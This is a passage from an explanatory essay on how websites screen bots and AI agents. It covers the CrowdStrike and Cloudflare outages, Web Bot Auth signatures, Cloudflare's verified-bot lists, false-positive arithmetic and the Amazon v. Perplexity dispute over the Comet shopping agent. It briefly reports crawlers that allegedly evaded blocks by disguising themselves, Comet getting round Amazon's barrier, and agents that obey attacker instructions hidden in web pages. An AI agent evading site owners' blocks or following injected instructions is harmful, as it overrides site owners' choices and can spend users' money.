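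A single owner has an advantage over firms that pool their data because it avoids disputes about trust, payment and law. This advantage is easier to reduce than one that came from the data itself. Better contracts or legal protection for firms that share in good faith could narrow the gap, though nobody has shown that they would close it.

### When one defence fails everywhere

Size has a cost that the formula leaves out. If many organisations rely on one operator, its mistakes reach all of them together.

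CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on an organisation's computers and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent Windows machines a file of new detection rules. The rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the software on each machine supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so the mismatch had done no harm. One of the new rules had to check the value, so the software tried to read it from beyond the end of its list in memory, and Windows crashed.

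CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the file crashed machines that took days to recover, and it was 29 July before about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were online again. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was nonetheless broad because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services, so a company with a small market share can still cause a large failure.

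The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 began in the system that distinguishes bots from people. The system uses a model to score how likely each request is to be automated, and the model reads a file listing the traits it should consider. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. The model normally uses about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed the file past the limit of 200, and the software that handles customers' traffic crashed.

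Visitors to sites that use Cloudflare began to see error pages at about 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems had recovered by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019 and said no other in more than six years had stopped most of its core traffic. ThousandEyes (2025), an outside monitor, found that a significant percentage of the Cloudflare-dependent services it tracks were returning errors within minutes.

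On an older version of the software, pages still loaded, but every visitor got a score of zero, so sites that had told Cloudflare to block bots turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors. Most customers could not log in to the control panel to change their settings, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare tool for telling people from bots, which was also down. Some firms may have found workarounds. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected firms to ask themselves, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether staff had moved work to personal devices. Such workarounds can create new security weaknesses.

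Both companies had built systems that deliver new rules everywhere almost at once, because attackers change their methods quickly. Cloudflare refreshes its list of traits every few minutes. Its annual report for 2024 presents the ability to change its entire network "in a matter of seconds" as a strength, but the same ability also spread the faulty file to every machine.

A large operator can limit the danger by releasing updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. It has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them. Before the outage, customers could choose to run an older version of the software, but that choice did not cover the rule files. Staged releases take longer, though, and Katti and colleagues saw repeat attackers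 reach different networks within a few minutes of each other.

If twenty small operators ran defence instead of one large one, their failures would happen separately. A hospital whose systems were down could send patients to another that was still working, and a customer whose operator failed could move to a competitor that hadn't. But if each small operator made serious mistakes as often as the large one would, the average site would be down for just as long. Small operators might even make more mistakes, since they have less money for testing.

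The twenty operators lose this benefit if they all automatically load the same shared file, because a single error in it can then bring them all down. They can avoid that danger by sharing reports and letting each operator test and decide for itself, but the attack can keep spreading while they test.

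## Screening agents at the entrance to websites

Website owners first screened automated visitors with robots.txt, a text file on the site that lists which bots may fetch which pages. They have used it for about thirty years, and reputable crawlers, the programs that fetch pages in bulk for search engines and archives, check the file and comply. Hogg and Hwang (2025), in *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, value this arrangement because each site set its own rules and no single company could lock a crawler out of the whole web. But owners can only state preferences in the file, as Nottingham (2026) points out in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, and a crawler's operator can ignore them.

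Website owners who wanted enforcement usually blocked network addresses. Many bots run on rented computers, where several firms may share an address or use it in turn, so a site that blocks an abusive bot may also block a harmless one. Nottingham adds that the harmless bot's operator has little recourse, because nobody explains the block or how to get it lifted. Sites can also check the line of text that identifies a browser, but anyone can copy it. Fingerprints of how a visitor types and scrolls are harder to fake, but at best they identify which product is visiting, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and not who is responsible for it.

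In May 2025 Cloudflare proposed that developers of bots and agents sign their requests cryptographically. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical rules, is now working on a standard for the scheme, called Web Bot Auth.

### How an agent signs a request

Suppose that the traveller's agent runs on the servers of a company with the web address agent.example, and that it wants to open the ticket page of a railway at rail.example. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, set out what happens:

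1. The agent company generates two linked keys, which are long numbers. It signs with the private key and keeps it secret. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but nobody can use that key to make one.
2. The company publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on agent.example.
3. Before the agent sends its request, its software signs the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the directory and an expiry time. It attaches the result in three headers, which are lines of information that accompany a web request. One gives the directory's address, another lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and the last is the signature itself.
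4. The railway's server, or a network such as Cloudflare's that stands in front of it, fetches the public key from the directory and checks the signature. If somebody has changed the site's name or the expiry time, the check fails. The server keeps a copy of the key, so later visits need no new fetch.
5. The railway decides whether to let the agent in.

A ticket tout's agent could pass the check as easily as the traveller's. A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at agent.example signed the request. Meunier and Major stress that the signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised what it is doing. They leave those questions to the site's policy.

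The railway can then recognise an agent company it has dealt with before, even if the company has moved to another cloud host or replaced its keys. A competitor also can't ruin the company's reputation by copying its name. Nottingham expects this to help small bots in particular, because they rarely control the addresses they use and lose their reputation when they move.

The scheme has technical weaknesses. If a signature covers only the site's name, anyone who intercepts it can reuse it on any page of that site until it expires, so Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. If a thief steals the private key, the company can remove the matching public key from its directory, but sites will keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the directory. More fundamentally, a company with a bad reputation can abandon its domain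 and register another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

They also write that site operators can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature. Most requests are unsigned, and these may come from people, harmless bots or attackers. Operators may still have good reasons to refuse unsigned agents.

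OpenAI was already signing its agent's requests when Cloudflare made the proposal, and Vercel, Shopify and Visa had implemented the scheme by that October. The scheme's specification was due for approval in April 2026, according to the group's charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, but Meunier and Major's version from September is still a working draft. Under the charter, the group should also avoid "architectural bottlenecks", and tracking or assigning reputation is outside its scope. A site operator who receives a valid signature from an unfamiliar company must therefore use another source to judge that company's reputation.

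### Verified bots, signed agents and registries

Many sites rely on Cloudflare, which keeps a list of bots and agents it has checked. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, an operator that wants its bot listed has to identify it honestly and not abuse its access, which includes obeying robots.txt and keeping to a reasonable rate of requests. The operator can prove the bot's identity with a Web Bot Auth signature, with a published list of IP addresses and a stable user-agent name, or through a lookup that links an IP address to a domain.

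The operator applies through a form in Cloudflare's control panel. Until August 2026 a Cloudflare employee reviewed each application by hand, and applicants told the company that the process felt like a black box. Laxman, in *BotBase for Operators*, explains that software now checks for duplicates and tests whether the proof of identity works, and that staff review doubtful cases. Applicants can track their applications, and rejected applicants get a reason and may apply again. Annual submissions have grown about sevenfold since 2023, and the directory holds hundreds of bots.

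Agents complicated this system because the company that runs an agent service usually doesn't give the agents their instructions. In August 2025 Cloudflare added a category for them called signed agents. *The age of agents* (Lee) lists three conditions for inclusion: end users direct the agent, the service signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and it complies with Cloudflare's policy. The first members were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Cloudflare's own remote browser for agents. Operators applied on the same form as for Verified bots, and in July 2026 Cloudflare merged the two categories. It now labels a bot "direct" if a single operator controls it and "intermediary" if many users do.

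By contrast, anyone can start a registry without Cloudflare's approval. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes a plain text file listing the addresses of key directories. A university could publish a registry of research crawlers, and a trade association could publish one of shopping agents. An agent company joins by persuading the curator to add its address, and a site can import several registries at once. Cloudflare publishes a registry of the bots it trusts, which sites outside its network can also use.

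### The objection to Cloudflare's list

In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* (2025), Nemethi calls per-request signatures the right foundation but objects that much of their practical value comes from a list that one company curates. A new agent that signs every request correctly still starts at a disadvantage because it isn't on the list. Hogg and Hwang had made a related complaint a month earlier about Cloudflare's tool for blocking AI crawlers. Cloudflare maintains the block list and can change it unilaterally, so its policy becomes the policy of a sizable part of the web. They also suspected a conflict of interest, since an upstart that competed with one of Cloudflare's partners might "conveniently end up on the block list".

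They offered no example of this, but Cloudflare has a clear conflict of interest. It rents out browsers to agents and hosts automated programs for thousands of other operators, and it also decides which agents deserve trust. It offers site owners tools to charge agents for access, too (*The Internet has a second audience*, 2026). However, it does not seem to have used its list of trusted agents to shield its own product from bot detection. Lee reports that traffic from Cloudflare's remote browser always gets a bot score of 1, the score for traffic that is certainly automated.

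Cloudflare openly acknowledges the leverage the list gives it. *Your site, your rules* (2026) describes the loss of trusted status across more than 20% of web domains as "a deterrent with teeth". An agent company can't escape this loss by switching providers.

Cloudflare replies that site owners make the final decision about who gets in and can change any default, and that anyone who dislikes its list can publish another. It says it wants an open system of curators that doesn't lock in its customers.

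Another defence of the list is that some companies that run bots are powerful too. Google uses the same crawler for its search index and for training AI models, so a publisher that refuses to supply training data risks disappearing from search results. A single newspaper has too little influence to make Google reconsider, but Willison, a software developer who writes about AI and has long thought this deeply unfair, wondered in July 2026 whether Cloudflare had enough. Nottingham makes the general point that tools for blocking bots shift power towards sites, which can be welcome or unwelcome depending on whether the site or the bot's operator had more power before.

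### Do site owners really choose?

Cloudflare's figures suggest that few site owners block AI bots when they have to turn on blocking themselves. In June 2024 AI bots visited about 39% of the million most popular sites on its network, and only 2.98% of sites blocked or challenged them, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic*. Some owners may have been happy to have the bots. But if most had never considered the question, they will probably not change a default that blocks agents either.

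Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) announced a default that blocks agents and training crawlers, but not search crawlers, on pages that carry advertising. It took effect on 15 September 2026 for sites new to Cloudflare. Because it covers only new sites and owners can switch it off, it affects a small part of the web for now, but its share will grow as more sites join.

Cloudflare (2026) argues for this default on the grounds that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page, which has little to do with harm. If the traveller's agent reads a timetable on a site funded by advertising, the site may lose a few cents, and the owner is entitled to object. The refusal isn't a false positive in the usual sense, because nobody has mistaken the agent for a dangerous one. But the owner is using tools built largely for security, and an agent company can't easily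 tell whether a security rule or a commercial one blocked its agent.

Website owners on Cloudflare's free plan can set separate rules for search, agents and training. Cloudflare's *BotBase* describes a tool that also lets owners look up an individual bot and set a rule for it, but only customers of the enterprise bot product can use it. The owner of a small bookshop can therefore block all agents, but has no comparably easy way to admit only the ones they want.

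Cloudflare's *Say it once* (2026) introduced a feature that lets website owners choose which kinds of bot to refuse in robots.txt. Cloudflare then writes the matching bot names into the file and updates them. This saves owners a lot of tedious work, but it also means that Cloudflare decides what counts as a training bot in a file that used to contain only the owner's decisions.

The other part of the reply, that anyone may publish a registry, is true but doesn't yet settle much. In October 2025 Cloudflare was still working on support for registries in its bot management products, and the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) was still presenting the format as a draft. A registry that no large network uses gives an agent access to very little. Cloudflare's list has influence because the company already protects so many sites, and a rival curator can't gain that reach by publishing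 a text file. Rival registries would have a better chance if Cloudflare let each customer replace its list with somebody else's in a few clicks, because customers could then drop the list and stay on the network.

Cloudflare cannot impose its rules on everyone. When it created robots.txt signals to express how bots may use a page, John Mueller of Google dismissed them as having no effect on any crawler or language model, PPC Land reports. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that crawlers that combine search and training would fall under the stricter rule. By August it had set four disclosure requirements under which such a crawler can avoid a block on sites that refuse training. The change may well be an improvement, but Cloudflare could make it within weeks and on its own authority, and Hogg and Hwang object to that discretion.

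### The dispute with Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, whose AI search engine answers questions with material from the web, of crawling sites that had forbidden it. Perplexity had allegedly changed the browser name its crawlers gave and rotated their addresses to avoid blocks. Cloudflare removed the company from its Verified list and added rules to detect the undeclared crawlers. Perplexity rejected the accusation and argued that its assistant fetches pages because a user has asked for something, which it did not consider crawling. (Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping agent is a separate matter.)

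If Cloudflare was right, the case shows why sites might want a large operator to screen visitors for them. The owners had already stated their wishes in robots.txt, but few could have worked out that visitors with ordinary browser names and changing addresses belonged to one company. Signatures wouldn't have helped, since a crawler that wants to go unnoticed doesn't sign its requests. Cloudflare had to use fingerprints and the traffic it sees across many sites.

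But the case fits badly with the claim that site owners decide. Cloudflare collected the evidence, judged it, imposed the penalty and sent the new detection rules to its customers. It also took a position on the open question of whether robots.txt binds an agent that a person has sent to read one page. Perplexity held that it does not, while Cloudflare requires agents as well as crawlers to follow robots.txt to get Verified status. Owners who agreed with Perplexity could have made an exception, but those who never looked at their settings enforced Cloudflare's position without knowing it.

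Cloudflare's rules list breaches that lead to removal from what it calls the "global allowlist", but they gave Perplexity no way to appeal to anyone independent. It's unclear how the matter ended. Cloudflare's documentation, updated in July 2026, still lists Perplexity-User, Perplexity's user-driven fetcher, as an example of a Verified bot in one of Cloudflare's older categories. Cloudflare may have readmitted it, or may have forgotten to remove the example.

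Cloudflare has since announced, in *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), that it would continuously evaluate whether listed bots respect robots.txt and slow down when a site tells them they are sending too many requests. Published criteria that apply to every bot leave less room for favouritism than one-off investigations do. Continuous checks also give the company more occasions to remove a bot from the list, so the lack of an outside appeal matters more.

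### Why most blocked visits can be harmless

A screen can be quite accurate and still block more harmless visits than harmful ones. In an invented example, agents make a million visits, 1% of them harmful, and the screen blocks 95% of harmful visits and 2% of harmless ones. It blocks 9,500 of the 10,000 harmful visits and 19,800 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the visits it blocks are harmless.

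In general, if *h* is the share of visits that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the screen catches, and *f* the share of harmless visits that it blocks by mistake, the harmless share of all blocked visits is

*f*(1 − *h*) / [*f*(1 − *h*) + *ch*]

The table keeps the same screen and changes only how many visits are harmful.

| Harmful share of visits | Harmful visits blocked | Harmless visits blocked | Harmless share of blocked visits |
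|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 19,980 | 95% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 68% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 18,000 | 16% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 10,000 | 2% |

An operator that advertises a catch rate of 95% tells its customers little about how many of the visits it blocks are harmful, because that share ranges from nearly all during a heavy attack to hardly any in a quiet month. If 1% of visits are harmful, the operator would have to cut the share of harmless visits it blocks from 2% to about 0.1% before nine out of ten blocked visits were harmful.

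A site owner may still be right to use the screen. If a harmful visit costs a shop 100 euros on average and refusing a harmless one costs it 1 euro, the screen prevents 950,000 euros of damage for 19,800 euros in lost profit. But the shop counts only its own losses, and not the harm to a start-up that loses a customer because its agent was refused, or to a blind person who relies on the agent to read the page. Owners will therefore tend to choose stricter screens than they would if they had to pay for all the consequences of a mistake.

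### One shared mistake or ten separate ones

It also matters whether sites wrongly refuse the same agents. Suppose a harmless agent needs to use ten sites, and each site's screen refuses 2% of harmless agents. This rate counts agents rather than visits, because a screen that misclassifies an agent's browser today will probably do so again tomorrow.

The chance that all ten sites refuse a harmless agent is 2% if they share one screen, but 0.02¹⁰, or about one in a hundred million billion, if they use separate screens that err independently. Out of 100,000 harmless agents, the shared screen would block about 2,000 from all ten sites, while the independent screens would almost certainly block none from all ten.

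Agents get an average of 0.2 refusals each, whether the shops share one screen or run independent ones. With a shared screen, every shop refuses the same 2% of agents. With independent screens, about 18% of agents get at least one refusal, but only 1.6% get two or more. Ten refusals for one agent are usually worse than one refusal each for ten agents. An agent that one shop refuses can usually buy the same book from another, and its principal may never notice, but an agent that every shop refuses can't buy the book.

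Real screens lie somewhere between these extremes. A mistake on Cloudflare's list can't exclude an agent from the whole web, and Cloudflare's customers don't all use the same settings. But screens from different companies aren't independent if they check for the same signs. Gundelach and colleagues found hundreds of sites that apparently refused a browser because of one word in its name. If half of each screen's errors came from a trait that all ten screens penalise, about 1% of harmless agents would be refused everywhere, even though ten different firms made the decisions. Having several operators protects agents from this only if the operators use different criteria.

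### Who gets turned away

There is little public data on how often this happens. Laxman reports how fast applications to Cloudflare's directory have grown, but not how many Cloudflare rejects or how often its screens block harmless visitors. The closest measurement for researchers comes from Gundelach and colleagues, who found that more than 15% of popular sites refused their own project's automated browsers. A researcher who studies the web this way will therefore miss a good part of it. The figure isn't an error rate, though, because many site owners may want to keep out all automation.

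Small crawlers have had particular trouble getting onto Cloudflare's list of verified bots. An older version of its *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, so that the bot would show up in Cloudflare's sampled data. A doctoral student's crawler that checked two hundred local newspapers once a day would have put little load on their servers, but it would have made too few requests to qualify. Cloudflare's current description of Verified bots doesn't mention the minimum, but people still act on it. *Cloudflare Verified Bot status*, a request for the monitoring service Uptime.com to apply for the list, argues that the service easily exceeds the threshold. Requests like this show how customers can come to expect a service to be on a voluntary list.

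Hogg and Hwang fear that blocking will cut off archives and academic researchers while large AI companies pay for access. Cloudflare's older categories include both groups, with the Internet Archive and the Library of Congress as examples, and website owners can still use those categories in custom rules. The eleven kinds of behaviour in the 2026 scheme include neither archiving nor research. Cloudflare also says that bots that reproduce content in full can't have Verified status. Read literally, this would rule out an archive that displays complete copies of old pages. Cloudflare presumably doesn't intend to exclude the Internet Archive, but a smaller archive would depend on Cloudflare making the same exception for it.

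More precise screening could prevent some of these mistakes. If a site can recognise only the agent service, it has to block all of the service's users to stop one of them. If 100 of 10,000 users are abusive, blocking the service also turns away 9,900 people who did nothing wrong. In November 2026 Cloudflare gave sites a way to act against a single account behind a shared agent, using a code that stands for that account (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). The company expects blanket blocking to become impractical once agents make up most of a site's traffic.

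This precision also makes users easier to recognise. Cloudflare concedes that its method of passing on trust from agent services may not extend beyond people "who can afford to be identifiable". Anonymous credentials, which prove cryptographically that someone meets a condition without revealing who they are, might reduce this problem. In *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), Cloudflare announced a coalition to take its ideas on agents and their users to standards bodies, but Rijo notes that it has not named the members. Agent companies and site owners therefore can't yet tell whose interests the coalition will represent.

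## When a platform blocks agents that compete with its own

Hogg and Hwang had no example of Cloudflare using its block list to favour a partner. A shop with its own shopping agent has a more direct motive to block other agents, because customers who can't use a rival's agent are more likely to use the shop's. Amazon has such an agent, and since 2025 it has been trying to keep Perplexity's off its site.

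Self-preferencing means that a company treats its own products better than competing ones on a platform it runs. The company uses security to justify this when it blocks a rival's product as dangerous but would accept the same risk from its own. A restriction is honest protection if the company would apply it to any product that posed the same risk, including its own.

### How one block can serve two purposes

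Suppose a rival's agent would bring a shop 3 million euros a year in profit from extra sales. It would also cause 1 million euros of fraud, and the shop would lose another 5 million because customers would stop using its own assistant and seeing its advertisements. Blocking the agent saves 6 million and costs 3 million, so the shop blocks it. A shop with no assistant or advertisements would save only 1 million by blocking the agent and lose the same 3 million, so it would let the agent in.

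If the fraud came to 4 million, both shops would block the agent, and the first would gain the 5 million as well. In general, let *s* be the harm a block prevents, *r* the revenue it shields from competition and *l* the profit on lost sales. The platform gains from blocking whenever *s* + *r* > *l*, but it would block for security alone only if *s* > *l*.

A rival's agent gets the same refusal whether the platform blocks it for security or to limit competition. Only the platform knows the security risk with any precision, and it has good reason to overstate it. Even its staff may not know which motive decided the matter, since security engineers can sincerely recommend a block that executives approve for other reasons. Outsiders can therefore learn more from how the platform applies the rule. If it exempts its own agent, or keeps the block after the rival has fixed the problem, security probably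 isn't the whole reason.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, discuss a similar test from US antitrust law, based on whether a company's conduct would make economic sense if it didn't exclude rivals. One of their examples is C.R. Bard's redesign of its biopsy gun, which shut out other companies' needles and achieved nothing else. Few blocks on agents will be that clear, because nearly all prevent some harm.

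### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet is a web browser that Perplexity released in 2025. It works much like Chrome but has an optional AI agent, the Assistant. The clearest account of it is in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which that digital rights group filed in support of Perplexity together with Mozilla and three other organisations. If a shopper asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon, the following happens:

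1. The browser, which runs on the shopper's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, along with the shopper's instruction.
3. Perplexity's AI systems choose the next action, such as opening a product page, and send it back.
4. The Assistant carries out the action in the browser, which sends the resulting request to Amazon.

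The cycle repeats until the task is done. Amazon receives each request from the shopper's own computer. If the shopper has logged in, the request includes a cookie, a string of characters that Amazon issued at login to recognise the account. According to EFF, the browser stores the password only on that computer and never sends it to Perplexity's servers, which never contact Amazon's directly. Perplexity's servers do receive screenshots, which can include past orders.

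### Amazon's reasons for keeping it out

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's agents were not welcome in its store. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round it, according to Amazon's complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon sued that November.

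Amazon's main complaint was that Perplexity concealed Comet's agent by leaving it out of the line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity had an obvious motive, since Amazon would have used the disclosure to block the Assistant. But the omission also kept Amazon from doing anything milder, such as asking the customer to confirm a purchase.

Amazon's evidence of danger was thin. In the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) noted Perplexity's point that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the risks that security researchers had reported. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and it was not Amazon. Perplexity also said it had dealt with the problems.

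Agents do pose a security risk, though. An agent may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, and if it is logged in to a shop, it could then spend the customer's money. On 30 November 2026, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reported a lawsuit over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works. If it doesn't, the failure harms Comet's users whichever sites they visit, and a ban from one shop would do little to protect them.

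Amazon also argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price, delivery method or product. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon does have its own shopping assistant to protect. In May 2026 it replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping, and *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (Axios, 2026) describes this as part of a general move towards assistants that will eventually buy things for people.

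A host of the podcast Retail Media Breakfast Club accuses Amazon of a double standard in the episode *Amazon Wants Your Store Open*. The host says Amazon treats a customer's permission as enough for its own agent to shop at another brand's store, but not for an outside agent to shop at Amazon. The accusation is much weaker if Amazon's agent stays away from stores that ask it to, because Amazon would then be following the rule it wants others to follow.

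### Who "accesses" Amazon's computers?

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

The platform could rely on a 2016 Ninth Circuit ruling in a case between Facebook and Power Ventures, a company that combined people's social media contacts on one page. The court, which hears federal appeals from the western states, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their logins. No court had applied that rule to AI agents before this dispute, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

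On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's Comet from shopping on Amazon until trial. She had indicated that it was a close call, but she found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customers' permission and without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

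At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, he added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy. Perplexity compared Comet with Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at the checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store's website. Amazon answered that Safari doesn't decide what to do next, whereas Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant.

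On 4 August the judges sided with Perplexity and cancelled the injunction. Smith reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. The Assistant is a tool, so the question was whether Perplexity used it to enter Amazon's computers. Smith found that the customer accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help, since only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon's computers, and receiving screenshots and sending back instructions does not by itself amount to entry.

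The judges in Power Ventures had assumed that the company accessed Facebook and discussed only whether that access was authorised, so the case did not settle the matter. Smith also relied on the principle that courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading might have made shoppers who used Comet accomplices to a crime.

The ruling covers only the meaning of "access" in two laws, on the facts in the court record. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and whether, on different facts, it might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself would be accessing Amazon's computers. Much seems to depend on where the software runs. Some agents use a remote browser on a company's servers, so the requests to Amazon come from the company's machines rather than the shopper's. The reasoning may not protect those agents, even though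 shoppers would hardly notice the difference.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but warns that Perplexity may still face legal trouble. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published the article, adds that courts will now have to examine how much each provider does for its users, and that nobody knows where the legal limit is. He recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. If the user is always the one who acts, Ticketmaster should perhaps have sued the brokers instead.

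Amazon asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues, and Chesney has set the trial for 27 September 2027, according to Miller's *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date* (2026).

### What Amazon can still do

The judges declined to treat Perplexity as a hacker, but they did not order Amazon to give Comet access. Rijo (2026) writes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar", which goes further than the opinion. A retailer needs no statute to block a visitor by technical means. Smith also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

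Amazon used both powers within a fortnight of the September decision. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the sites where Muse shops. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that continued access by an unauthorised agent broke the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day, and that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. The complaint accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted. The judges confined their ruling to the facts before them, so new facts about how Comet works could matter a great deal.

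Amazon's objections to Muse show how a platform can have both security and business reasons for blocking an agent. Most of these objections would more easily justify conditions on access than a ban.

| Amazon's objection | A narrower remedy |
|---|---|
| Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing | Admit agents that identify themselves |
| It appears to capture and store customers' login details | Offer agents a limited login that the customer can cancel |
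| It scrapes account data | Close the most sensitive account pages to agents |
| It bypasses the personalisation in Amazon's pages | None needed for security, because the customer chose to shop this way |

Meta had already said that it keeps passwords and payment details in secure storage, where Muse cannot see them. Building a limited login would also cost Amazon money, and it might reasonably object to paying for a competitor's convenience. But an agent that met the first three conditions would be a good test of Amazon's motives. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests under Web Bot Auth, so if Amazon blocks that agent too, concealment can't be the reason.

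Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, offered a different defence, comparing shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. This fairly describes an app that lists the restaurant's dishes and takes the orders itself, but the comparison fits less well when an agent uses the customer's own account, as Comet does. Such an agent is more like a flatmate whom the customer sends to collect a meal, and a restaurant that refuses to appear in an app will usually still hand the meal to the flatmate.

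Platforms can use contract terms to put pressure on customers. Pattison and colleagues report that the head of product at X threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access. Someone who might lose an account for using an agent will probably stop, even if the platform can't reliably detect the agent. Goldman worries that websites will put up more barriers like this, and that people could get into legal trouble without realising it. He accepts that site operators need some legal protection against hostile visitors, but expects them to claim more protection than they are given.

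A platform may also sue for trespass to chattels, which is interference with someone else's movable property, such as a server. In 2000 a court ordered an auction aggregator to stop crawling eBay after its crawler generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court rejected a claim over mass emails because they had not damaged or impaired Intel's servers. A single agent making one purchase is also unlikely to damage or impair a platform's servers.

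Perplexity got to argue its case in court mainly because Amazon could not keep Comet out by itself and asked a court for help. Meta is in a weaker position because Amazon has blocked Muse without needing a court, and US antitrust law imposes no general duty to help competitors, a rule that Pattison and colleagues trace to the Supreme Court's 2004 *Trinko* decision. A platform with effective technical barriers may therefore face less outside control than one whose barriers can be bypassed. Shoppers can go to another shop, but a company that sells a shopping agent has no substitute for Amazon's customers.

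### Three principles for agents that act for a user

Pattison and colleagues want to change the law rather than stretch existing law. Their paper, which appeared in July, a few weeks before the Ninth Circuit's ruling, proposes three principles.

Users who are entitled to reach some content or service should be allowed to do so through an authenticated agent, with a strong presumption against blocking it. The agent exercises the user's delegated right rather than one of its own, much as a surrogate who makes medical decisions exercises the patient's authority. Pattison and colleagues compare choosing an agent to choosing a browser.

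**Transparency** applies to both platforms and agents. Platforms should disclose which agents they admit, which they block and why. Agents should identify themselves and the people they act for, but where a person could have visited anonymously, the agent should by default show only that somebody has authorised it.

Under **proportional restriction**, a platform may restrict agents only in response to concrete risks, shown by past incidents or by safety tests that reveal a credible way for harm to occur. The restriction must reduce the risk, no milder measure may be sufficient, and the costs must not exceed the benefits. A platform may restrict agents to prevent fraud, manage server load or protect other people's privacy, but not to shield its own agent from competition.

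Both companies fell short of these standards in the Comet dispute. Perplexity did not identify its agent, and Amazon demanded a complete ban based on limited evidence. The dispute also shows why the principles must be applied together. If a platform may block agents for any reason, requiring them to identify themselves only makes them easier to block. Platforms required to admit harmless agents must also be able to recognise them, or they cannot keep harmful ones out.

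### Testing the principles on hard cases

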